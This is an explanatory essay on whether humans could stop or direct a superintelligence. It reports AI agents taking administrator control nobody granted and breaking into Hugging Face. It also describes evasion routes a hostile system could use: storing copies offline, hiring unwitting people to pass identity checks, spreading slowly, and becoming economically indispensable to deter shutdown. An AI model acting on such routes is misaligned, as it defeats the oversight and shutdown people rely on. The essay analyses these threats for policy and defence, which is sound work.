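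The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* called the evidence on autonomous replication speculative and conflicting, but it relied on two studies from 2025. Newer results show that models can make copies that make further copies, but not how long those copies would last once people were trying to remove them. A superintelligence would presumably be much better at both copying itself and keeping the copies running, provided it could find machines big enough to run on.

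### Smaller copies, stored copies and human helpers

The need for large amounts of hardware might not limit a superintelligence for long. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from smaller models, and a superintelligence could work on the problem too. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level intelligence, at least, doesn't need a data centre. Nobody knows how far a superintelligence could shrink without losing the abilities that make it dangerous. Today, models small enough to run unnoticed on household devices are much weaker than larger ones. If that remains true, people could concentrate on shutting down the large copies and leave the small ones running for a while.

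A copy can also survive without running. Five terabytes fit on an ordinary hard disk, which needs no electricity in storage. Cutting the power everywhere would stop every running copy without deleting the stored ones, and someone could start the system again years later. Shutting it down permanently therefore requires either finding every disk or keeping control of every computer powerful enough to run the model.

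People could help the system, knowingly or not. Identity checks made it hard for the models in *RepliBench* to rent computing, but a person can pass those checks on a system's behalf. The system could use stolen or earned money to hire a contractor who believed the client was an ordinary company. Others might help for profit or out of sympathy, and a government might shelter a copy because it was useful. People trying to shut the copies down could also use persuasion and payment, and the helpers would be a weak point for the system, since the police can question them and trace their payments.

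### Dependence

A system that people rely on has less need to hide, because its operators may not dare to switch it off. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, raises a milder form of this worry for businesses, warning that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world and advising organisations to plan for one.

The more the economy depends on a system, the more evidence people will want before they shut it down. Suppose a shutdown costs C and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that would cost H. The shutdown is worth its cost only if the probability of catastrophe exceeds C/H. If a shutdown costs $1 trillion and a catastrophe would cost $50 trillion, the threshold is 2%. If the economy comes to rely on the system so heavily that a shutdown costs $10 trillion, the threshold rises to 20%. A hostile system could therefore protect itself by being useful, and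 its developer would welcome the revenue from that use.

Governments can limit the harm that shutting down AI systems would cause. Hospitals, banks and power companies could keep staff who know how to work without AI and have them practise it, much as hospitals test their emergency generators. They could also buy AI from several suppliers, although that helps only if the suppliers' models don't fail together. Spare capacity costs money every year and is useful only in a crisis, so companies in a competitive market will tend to have too little of it unless regulators require more.

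### Intelligence and power

Some researchers think that scenarios like these overestimate what intelligence alone can do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. However intelligent a system is, it can act only through the machines, money and people it can get hold of. Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan add in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability.

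The distinction is sound, and it implies that a newly escaped system would be at its weakest, with few copies, little money and nobody depending on it yet. But a capable system can earn or steal what it lacks, and people hand over a lot voluntarily. OpenAI's agents took administrator control of machines that nobody had given them. Companies connect AI agents to their code and email because this makes the agents more useful.

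Organisations that change slowly can make a shutdown both easier and harder. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt AI will still be able to work without it for most of that time, which keeps the harm from a shutdown tolerable. But the same hospital may take just as long to fix its security holes. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would be unstoppable from its first day, but a weaker reason to think that people could still stop it after several years of ordinary commercial use.

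### Hardening the targets

People could protect the things a hostile system would need to attack, rather than chase its copies. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) calls for resilience to be a core part of national AI strategy. Another RAND paper, *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, suggests that practical safeguards could protect infrastructure even from a superintelligence. Its proposals include keeping critical computers off all networks, blocking radio signals, limiting the flow of data, and using cryptography.

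The forum post *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* replies that people have already beaten several of these safeguards. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, got into a plant that was not connected to the internet. Cryptography doesn't help if someone talks an employee into giving up the key.

The RAND paper proposes guarding against persuasion by requiring several people to act together to bypass a control. If a superintelligence had a one-half chance of persuading each of ten guards, and their decisions were independent, it would persuade all ten about once in a thousand attempts. But their decisions may not be independent, because a forged order from the director or a convincing false emergency could fool all ten at once. The arrangement would work better if the guards had different sources of information and could not hear from the system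 directly.

Scale is a bigger problem. Hardening would have to cover weapons, water, food, nuclear plants and self-driving cars, and it would have to happen before the system was loose. It might also fail against weapons based on science that people don't yet have. But hardening works regardless of who built the attacking system or what its goals are, so it also protects against criminals, hostile states and open models that nobody can recall. That makes it worth paying for even if it would only slow a superintelligence down, because the other measures take time.

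### How early people notice

Zhou and Freeman expect a small self-copying model to spread slowly, with a doubling time of days. If the number of copies doubles every d days and people remove a fraction r of them each day, the number shrinks only if

r > 1 − 2^(−1/d).

If the number of copies doubled every three days, people would have to remove more than 21% of all copies each day to make the number fall, counting copies they hadn't yet found. If it doubled every day, they would have to remove more than half. The table starts with one copy, assumes the number doubles every three days, and shows how many copies would be left after a single sweep that removed 99.9% of them.

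| Days before people act | Copies by then | Copies left after the sweep |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 13 | Probably none |
| 30 | About 1,000 | About 1 |
| 45 | About 33,000 | About 33 |
| 60 | About 1 million | About 1,000, which would be a million again in 30 days |

OpenAI stopped its agents after they had been on the internet for 11 days. A system that had copied itself at this rate for 11 days would still be on few enough machines for people to examine each one. After two months, removing all but one in a thousand copies would achieve almost nothing unless people also fixed the weaknesses that let the copies in.

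Real growth would be less regular and would slow as the system ran out of suitable machines, which would happen much sooner for a large model than for a small one. A superintelligence might spread faster than this, or it might deliberately spread slowly and behave normally until people depended on it. To detect it early, people would then have to recognise a system that was trying not to be noticed.

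Acting early is easier, but the evidence is weakest then. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found gaps in detection and no agreed threshold for an emergency response. Without a threshold, whoever is on duty has to weigh a definite interruption against a danger that will usually turn out to be a false alarm. OpenAI's staff faced this choice in late June 2026 and advised against stopping the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

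## Whether people could direct a willing superintelligence

Aguirre thinks that control would be impossible or meaningless even if developers built a superintelligence that accepted shutdown, stayed where people put it and sincerely tried to carry out instructions. People would still have to decide what to tell it, follow what it was doing and notice when an instruction had been a mistake, though they would not have to outwit it or hunt down its copies.

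### Aguirre's three arguments

Aguirre defines meaningful control by five abilities, from understanding a system to shutting it down. *Control Inversion* gives three reasons why people could not have them all over a superintelligence:

- Control is a contest. It sets people against something faster, more strategic and more capable, so they would eventually lose whatever restrictions they began with.
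- The two sides are too unequal in speed, complexity and depth of thought. This would hold even if developers had aligned the system perfectly.
- Companies and states compete with one another, and the economy rewards those who delegate, so they would weaken or abandon whatever control they had.

The contest argument applies only if people and the system want different things. A willing system removes most of that difference, though perhaps not all. Aguirre points out in *Keep the Future Human* that a chatbot refuses to help someone mix a poison. The refusal is probably good, but the chatbot is still not doing what its user asked. A superintelligence with sound values might refuse its operators in the same way, and they might not be able to tell whether it was right.

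The argument from inequality is more challenging because it assumes the developers get everything they hope for. Aguirre leaves open one way they might keep control, which is to build the superintelligence from formally verified systems, work with extreme care and expand its abilities gradually. He thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities.

### The slow executive

Aguirre's main illustration is a chief executive who experiences time at 1/50 the rate of her fast-growing company. One of her working days lasts as long as fifty of her employees', or ten working weeks. If she thinks about a question for an hour, the person who asked it waits more than six working days for the answer. Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, retells the story so that she sleeps through whole working weeks and her staff begin to work around her.

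Suppose that twenty matters a day need a chief executive's decision, and that she spends 24 minutes on each, which fills an eight-hour day. If the company runs 50 times faster than she does, 1,000 matters come up during one of her days. She can consider twenty properly and take the other 980 on trust, or she can give each one 29 seconds. The company is also growing. If the number of decisions doubles every company year, it doubles every week for her, and after four weeks she is reviewing one decision in 800.

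She could choose her twenty at random. If 5% of the original 1,000 decisions are bad, her sample has about a 64% chance of including at least one. If only one of the 1,000 is bad, the chance is 2%. Sampling would reveal common faults but would probably miss a rare, disastrous one.

She would do better to spend her time on the decisions that matter most, as executives already do. But she can't read a thousand decisions to find the top twenty, so her staff would have to pick them. Even loyal staff would then have a great deal of power over her, because they would decide what counts as important.

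The difference in speed is partly a choice, though. Willing staff can wait for an answer, and a developer can run a machine less. Running it for about ten minutes in each eight-hour day would cancel a fifty-fold speed advantage. Aguirre himself notes that the makers of AI chips could build in a speed limit, or a licence to run that people must keep renewing. Operators would lose much of what they had paid for, but a developer that cared enough about control could accept such limits.

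Slowing the machine down would not make its work easier to understand. What it could have thought through in ten minutes at full speed would still be a day's work by something far cleverer than the person reading it. Aguirre compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. He argues that the fern would not control the company even if the bylaws required the company to do what the fern wanted.

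The comparison to a fern is too pessimistic, because people can state a goal and object to a result, which a fern can't do. A closer comparison is a child who inherits a chemical company. She can order the managers to stop poisoning the river and check whether the fish come back, but she can't tell whether the managers have moved the waste somewhere worse. People might similarly be able to judge only those results of a superintelligence's work that they can see and thought to ask about.

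### The law of requisite variety

Aguirre also offers a formal version of the argument, based on a law that W. Ross Ashby published in 1956. Ashby worked in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Suppose that D different disturbances can push something off course, and that a regulator has R different responses. Suppose also that no response produces the same outcome for two different disturbances. The regulator then can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below D/R. If "variety" means the logarithm of the number of possibilities, this becomes

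variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses.

For example, an operator with 20 responses to 1,000 possible faults will face at least 50 different outcomes. If only one outcome is acceptable, she needs 1,000 responses to guarantee it.

Aguirre states, as a rough rule, that a control system needs as many knobs and dials as the thing it controls has degrees of freedom. This holds only if the goal is to fix everything the system does. A thermostat can only turn the heating on or off, yet it keeps a room near 20 degrees while more than a trillion trillion air molecules move unpredictably. This works because nobody needs to control where each molecule goes, and heating warms the room however they are arranged. Similarly, an off switch is a single response that works for every fault, provided that stopping is safe.

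People can also get variety from a machine. A pilot has a handful of controls, and the flight computer makes the thousands of small corrections that keep the aircraft steady. A willing superintelligence would likewise deal with most disturbances itself. Chin and colleagues list four things that anyone needs to be in control: requisite variety; the ability to set and reset goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; and parts whose goals fit the overall goal. Someone who gets her variety from a machine therefore depends heavily on the machine's goals fitting hers.

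The law does limit control when people care about many particular things and each fault needs its own remedy. Chin and colleagues treat how often a controller can intervene as part of its variety, and an operator who acts once a day can't correct a fault that does its damage in a minute. But this is far from proving that control is impossible. Aguirre writes that the impossibility "approaches a mathematical fact" and concedes in a note that the formal results are less thorough than those of pure mathematics. That concession is too small for this law, because the theorem is sound but doesn't imply that people need to match a superintelligence to direct it.

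### Boards, voters and clients

People already direct others who are faster and more expert than they are. An outside director who gives a firm five days a year works one day for every fifty its managers work, the same ratio as in Aguirre's example. The board can still approve large purchases, set the managers' pay and dismiss the chief executive, so a fifty-to-one gap in working time doesn't rule out control.

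Unlike the slow executive, the director thinks as fast as the managers do, so in a crisis she can come in every day and catch up. If the slow executive spent two full days on an emergency, a hundred working days would pass at her company.

Voters and clients can direct experts without having much expertise themselves. Most voters can't assess a finance ministry's forecasts, but they notice prices and hospital queues, and opposition parties and journalists benefit from exposing what ministers want to hide. A client who can't judge a legal argument can still decide whether to settle, ask a second lawyer, and sue the first for negligence. These arrangements often fail, and boards sometimes miss a fraud for years, but they work well enough because of conditions that might not hold for a superintelligence.

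| What keeps experts answerable | Among people | With a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Rival experts | Auditors, opposition parties and other lawyers understand the work and gain by finding faults | Other AIs might be able to check it, but could have the same faults |
| Courts and dismissal | Experts fear losing their money, career or freedom | People could stop or retrain it, but only once they recognised that something was wrong |
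| Shared limits | Experts sleep, and think about as fast as the people they serve | It could do years of work between reviews |
| Mutual need | Firms need customers and workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers | It, and those who own it, might need most people for very little |

Of these conditions, rivalry between experts would be the easiest to reproduce. Systems from different developers could examine one another's advice, and finding a flaw is often easier than producing the work. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, hopes that AI monitoring will keep people in control and aligned AIs ahead of misaligned ones. According to *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Barak expects people to lose control quickly on the current path. His alternative would need a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set one. The UK AI Security Institute reported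 in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, so monitoring would also have to improve just to keep up.

Rival AIs help only if they are independent. *What Success Might Look Like*, a short story about a good outcome, describes a chief executive named Alice whose company runs a superintelligence. Alice can't understand the details of its work, and she relies on an assistant named Bob to look after her and carry out her plans. Bob is a copy of the superintelligence, so he can't give her an independent opinion of it, and her life goes well only because the superintelligence is honest.

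Aguirre raises a related objection to the AI companies' plan of having each generation of AI align the next. He imagines that the fern charms a six-year-old, who writes instructions for a seven-year-old, and so on up to the head of General Motors. Each step may seem to work, but the company will do what the fern wants only as far as its managers and shareholders happen to care about ferns. This is a good objection to any chain that nobody can check from end to end, but it is weaker where people can test the final product themselves, as they can with a bridge or a machine-checked proof.

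Another proposal, from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), is to hold AI systems to the duties of a professional adviser, which include loyalty, openness about their actions and informed consent for important decisions. The systems would also help their operators forecast the long-term effects of a choice. A patient can give informed consent to an operation she could not perform, because the surgeon can explain the options and risks in ordinary words. People could probably consent to many of a superintelligence's decisions in the same way. But other surgeons can testify if an explanation was misleading, whereas the superintelligence might be the only one able to judge its own explanations and forecasts.

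People also don't have to approve every action. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that they need enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop the activity. Limited permissions, automated monitoring and rehearsed procedures reduce how much they have to watch. The slow executive could forbid anyone to spend more than a million dollars without her signature, and that rule would work however fast her staff acted. She would also need to cap total spending, or her staff could make fifty purchases of $900,000 each in the time she took to read about one.

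### Pressure to delegate

Even people who could direct a superintelligence might decide not to. Suppose a project takes a hundred decisions, each depending on the one before, and a person needs an hour for each. A machine fifty times faster finishes in two hours. A firm that has a person work through every step needs at least twelve working days, so it will lose customers to any rival that trusts its machine.

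Aguirre describes a chief executive whose competitors all have AI aides, and a military commander whose enemy has AI-enhanced command and control. Their own AI's advice is good "over and over again", until the human's job is to click "yes, go ahead". The AI could then be perfectly obedient and still make every decision. The human would be in a position similar to a constitutional monarch's, since the law requires the monarch's signature but ministers decide what the monarch signs.

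AI companies have already begun handing their own work over to AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude was writing over 90% of the company's code in September. The figure shows how quickly a firm will hand over work once a machine does it well, but it doesn't show that engineers have lost control, because they can still choose what to build.

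In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from single firms to whole societies. They argue that economies and states have served people's interests only because they needed people to take part. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated or content. Companies that gained by replacing people could spend the money on changing laws and opinions, making it easier to replace more people. They conclude that people could permanently lose their influence even if no AI sought power.

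Their mechanism is plausible but not inevitable. A law that required human judges or human approval for certain decisions would bind every firm in a country, so no firm there would lose customers to a domestic rival by complying. Governments would need to know how much companies had already delegated. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wants AI companies to report how much of their own development work they have automated, so that governments can find out quickly.

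### Relying on alignment instead of control

If people can't direct a superintelligence in any detail, developers could instead try to give it good goals, and people would let it act on them. Supporters often begin with self-driving cars. As Mills (2026) summarises in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, they argue that once the statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, if at all. Likewise, they argue that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases and prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical.

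*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who imagines a godlike AI that people are satisfied is fully aligned and writes, "I’d rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Human control also has dangers. Yampolskiy observes that people are not safe to themselves or others, so a machine that obeys them may do harm. A perfectly obedient superintelligence would give whoever commanded it enormous power over everyone else. This danger is a better reason to want a system with its own values than any comparison with cars.

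The main argument against handing over control to a superintelligence is that its developers might be wrong about its alignment. Suppose they have a 10% chance of mistaking a misaligned system for an aligned one, and their means of control would fail to stop such a system 30% of the time. The chance of disaster is then 3% if they keep control and 10% if they give it up. If control would always fail against a misaligned superintelligence, keeping it would not reduce the risk, so the case for handing over is strongest for developers who already think control is hopeless. Even for them, it is a bad choice without unusually good evidence of alignment, and long good behaviour is weak evidence if a misaligned system would behave well too.

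Teslo objects to a handover even if everything goes well, because people would be kept in comfort but would no longer decide the direction of their civilisation. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have agreed to the handover. The car comparison fails here, because a passenger still chooses the destination.

Yampolskiy concludes that human control of a superintelligence is unsafe and that giving it up leaves people at the mercy of the AI. He doesn't expect merging humans with machines to help, since the slower human part would have nothing to contribute and would eventually drop out. Although his argument treats control as all or nothing, people can also hand over part of it. A patient under anaesthetic can't direct the surgeon, but the surgeon's authority covers only that operation and ends with it. Handing over particular decisions is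 much less dangerous while people can take them back, though that gets harder as they forget how to do the work themselves.

### The dispute over handover

AI companies began to quarrel publicly about this in late 2026, and the belief that humanity should hand over its future became known as "handoverism". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience in October that the industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would replace humans as the driving force of society. He described the consensus as an intuition that this was inevitable, not a belief that it was good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). OpenAI published the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were his own.

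An employee of a large AI company told Teslo much the same thing. The employee did not prefer handover, but it seemed the only option after superintelligence and better than everyone dying. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she wrote, so the figure is her impression rather than a survey result.

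On 25 November Mills reported for Axios that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. She cited earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay he suggested a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward. He also said there would be many cases where people would want to stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

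Amodei answered the same day in a post quoted in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026): "I do not believe that we should 'surrender human free will' to AI systems." He called the suggestion absurd and argued that no gain in efficiency or security was worth giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he said would not be justified even if it made decisions more efficiently. Axios stood by its report.

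Amodei mainly distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He supports much of this task automation, but would slow or stop some of it if it threatened severe job losses, or if AI built the next generation of AI without enough human supervision. According to *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he added that people may want to keep doing some things that AI does better, so that they still understand and control what matters to them.

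Observers disagreed about whether to believe Amodei's denial. Mowshowitz judged that it matched Amodei's consistent public position. Williams thought it was reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and pointed to more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Those statements are stronger evidence about the company than about Amodei. His quoted remarks about life-critical cases fit his distinction between governing and doing tasks, and the passage about the economy described one possibility.

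The distinction itself is harder to defend. If AI systems did most of a health ministry's work, including the research, the budgets and the drafting of rules, the minister would still have legal authority but might have little idea what to change. Amodei's rivals have the same problem. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept one. Amodei accused unnamed executives of using phrases such as "human control and agency" without changing what their companies build. Mowshowitz thinks none of the companies has a workable plan for staying in charge, and that every alternative to handover is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence at all.

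## What it takes for one developer to win

People who want to build superintelligence despite the risk often argue that a rival will otherwise build it first and win. They rarely explain what winning would mean, or how a company or country could turn a head start of a few months into a lasting advantage.

### Four meanings of winning

A decisive strategic advantage is the ability to dominate the world, while a singleton is a world that already has a single decision-maker at the top. According to Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005), that decision-maker can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain. A country could have a decisive strategic advantage without forming a singleton if it declined to use that advantage, and countries too evenly matched to conquer one another could still form a singleton by treaty.

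"Winning" can mean at least four things:

- Being first: a developer builds a superintelligence before anyone else, if only by a day.
- Staying ahead: its systems remain better than its rivals' for years afterwards.
- Being able to stop others: it can prevent rivals from building a superintelligence, for example by sabotaging their data centres.
- Dominating the world: it can impose its will on every other state, including on matters that have nothing to do with AI.

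The United States built the first atomic bomb in 1945 and stayed ahead for years, but it neither stopped the Soviet Union from testing one in 1949 nor dominated the world.

Advocates of racing usually have in mind domination or something close to it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. In a forum post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz separates four claims that such arguments tend to treat as one: that some possible AI would give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States could build it soon enough to justify the investment, that this would be good, and that trying remains the best policy even after rivals react. Someone could accept that such an AI is possible and still doubt that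 any country can get it before its rivals respond.

### How a small lead could grow

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that machines able to surpass people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. Each generation could then design a better one, and he called the result an intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen through software alone. Better AI systems add to the research workforce, which then produces still better systems. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at running costs like today's, a leading developer's existing computers could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas the leading companies now employ thousands.

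The philosopher Toby Ord points out that this loop would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind (Ord, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another, and progress is measured in "normal months", where a normal month is how far frontier research advances in a month without much help from AI. While both work at normal speed, the gap stays at three normal months. Then the leader's AI becomes good enough to make research ten times as fast.

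If the follower reaches the same point three months later, the leader, working ten times as fast as before, has already made thirty months of progress at the normal pace. The gap stops growing once the follower speeds up too, and the follower is still only three months behind by the calendar. For comparison, thirty months separate GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, from the best models of September 2025.

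The table shows the gap, in normal months, for three kinds of follower. The last kind starts copying the leader when the leader speeds up, and after one month it always has everything the leader had a month earlier.

| Months since the leader sped up | Follower never speeds up | Follower speeds up after three months | Follower copies with a one-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 10 |
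| 3 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| 6 | 57 | 30 | 10 |
| 12 | 111 | 30 | 10 |

At a steady speed of research, the gap in capability equals the follower's delay multiplied by that speed. The same lead in time can therefore become a large lead in capability when research is faster. The lead in time grows only if something, such as a shortage of chips, keeps the follower from speeding up.

Copying helps the follower most if it is quick. With a delay of three days instead of a month, the gap would shrink to about one normal month, less than before the leader sped up. But the follower also needs hardware to run a stolen system. If it steals everything once and catches up, but can then run research at only five times normal speed while the leader runs at ten, it falls behind again by five normal months every month.

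Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, applied similar reasoning to history in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He argued that one project could pull away even if progress were gradual and spread across many projects. If a lead of about thirty years was once enough for a nation to gain a decisive advantage, three years would be enough when technology advances ten times as fast, and about four months when it advances a hundred times as fast. Kokotajlo recognised that this fails if secrets also leak ten times as fast. In a later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that one of the post's key arguments had an important flaw, and he recommended against including it in a collection of the year's best. The arithmetic about delay and speed still holds, but it doesn't establish how large a lead must be to be decisive.

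### Whether AI already speeds up AI research

The best evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks in autumn 2026 examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

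The main measurement uses an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate of improvement, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take part of the conclusion on trust.

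A doubling of progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was not part of the assessment. Since progress also depends on training compute, which AI doesn't speed up directly, doubling it requires better methods to arrive two to three times as fast. Finding those methods takes both labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

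speed of discovery = √(labour × compute for experiments),

so with the same compute, labour has to become four to nine times as productive. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve.

This is a tenfold speed-up of researchers, whereas the worked example assumed a tenfold speed-up of progress. At the twofold pace that METR measured, a three-month lead is worth six months of progress at the normal pace, which matters commercially but is far from domination. Cotra worries more that the acceleration could compound, and a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

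*TasteVal* (2026) tests a narrower skill, "experimental taste", which means choosing good experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research, each with a limit of 40 hours on one high-end chip. The models only designed the experiments, and the same separate AI wrote the code in every run. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared each result with the best human attempt at the same problem, drawn from a pool of 24 experts.

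Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much. The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If the faster rate continued, a follower three months behind would have an AI researcher half as efficient as the leader's.

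The quality of the final results doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, without accelerating, so the speed at which models reached good answers improved much faster than the quality of their final answers. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems on which a model can check its work quickly, which isn't possible for many important research decisions. A research director who commits a year's computing budget to a new type of model may not learn for months whether it was a mistake.

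### How far apart the developers are

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which appeared to match leading American models at a fraction of their cost, despite American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. *Decisive Economic Advantage* notes that many people concluded from this that followers would inevitably catch up. They had not done so by December 2026, when the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were Chinese and still some months behind the strongest closed models. Jaffe and Sherburn tested three Chinese models, two versions of Kimi and one of GLM, but left them out of their trend for the frontier.

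Public models may also understate the gap, because developers don't release everything they have. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), points out that the acceleration at Anthropic shows up only when unreleased models are included. He adds that AI companies use roughly 10,000 times as much computing power on their own AI as outsiders do. Two developers with equally good public products could therefore be far apart in AI-assisted research. A government trying to judge who is ahead would need information about both unreleased models and internal computing use.

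A lag of some months, about the same as the gap in the worked example, would matter little if research moved at normal speed but a great deal at ten times that speed. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether research will accelerate that much, and whether the leader could then use its advantage before others caught up.

### Doubts about the explosion

Rendall and colleagues name Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* as perhaps one of the two strongest pieces against an intelligence explosion. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) places him among critics who find too little support for the premise that growth will accelerate rapidly, or for assumptions about what more intelligence would achieve in practice.

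Economists' models show what the growth premise requires. Let A be the efficiency of AI researchers and C the computing power they run on, so that their total labour is CA. In a standard model that Ord describes, the growth rate of A is

Ȧ/A = δ C^λ A^(λ − β),

where Ȧ is the rate at which A increases and δ is a constant. λ is at most 1 and reflects duplicated effort, since twice as many researchers usually produce less than twice as much. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If computing power stays fixed, growth speeds up only if λ is greater than β. Otherwise each improvement makes the next one take at least as long, relative to its size.

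The limited historical data point towards acceleration. Chan and colleagues use a number, r, that is above 1 when growth speeds up and below 1 when it fades, and cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and no other bottleneck emerged, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. Those conditions are far from certain, because experiments may need more computing power as models grow, some tasks may be hard to automate, and training a large model can take three months or more.

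Ord focuses on the time between one AI and the improved AI it helps to build. In some models, growth approaches infinity at a definite date, which would require this time to shrink towards zero. Ord considers that highly unlikely and expects growth to accelerate, settle at a fast but steady rate, and eventually level off.

If no round of improvement can take less than three months, a follower three months behind is at most one round behind, though a single round could still bring a large gain. When progress levels off, the follower can catch up within three months if it levels off at the same point. It might not, since the limits could come from the AI that started the process, as Ord notes. A follower that began with a different design could stop below the leader or overtake it.

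If such limits stall progress before superintelligence, nobody wins in any of the four senses. If they only hold progress to a moderate pace, some developer will still be first, but staying ahead, stopping others and dominating the world all become harder.

### Theft and diffusion

Leonard Dung, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Matthew Rendall cite analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Even Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to race, thinks China has a clear path to being competitive unless American AI companies greatly improve their security. Rivals can also learn by hiring a company's staff or by discovering that something is possible. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which suggests that the company thinks its secrets are valuable and easy to use.

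Copying undermines every kind of win, including being first, because a thief with more computing power could overtake the developer it stole from. Stolen weights are useful at once. The knowledge of how to train the next model is harder to steal because it is spread over many people and programs, and it goes out of date sooner as research speeds up. A leader that automates its research might also need fewer employees who know its secrets, and it could use its AI to protect those secrets. But the follower's AI would be looking for ways in, and AI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

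### Nuclear weapons, factories and resistance

The political scientist James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that a country far ahead in AI could still be unable to dominate a nuclear-armed rival by force. It would have to destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack or shoot down whatever survived. It couldn't rehearse either under real conditions, and the rival could respond with decoys, random movements, other ways of delivering warheads, and command systems with no network connection.

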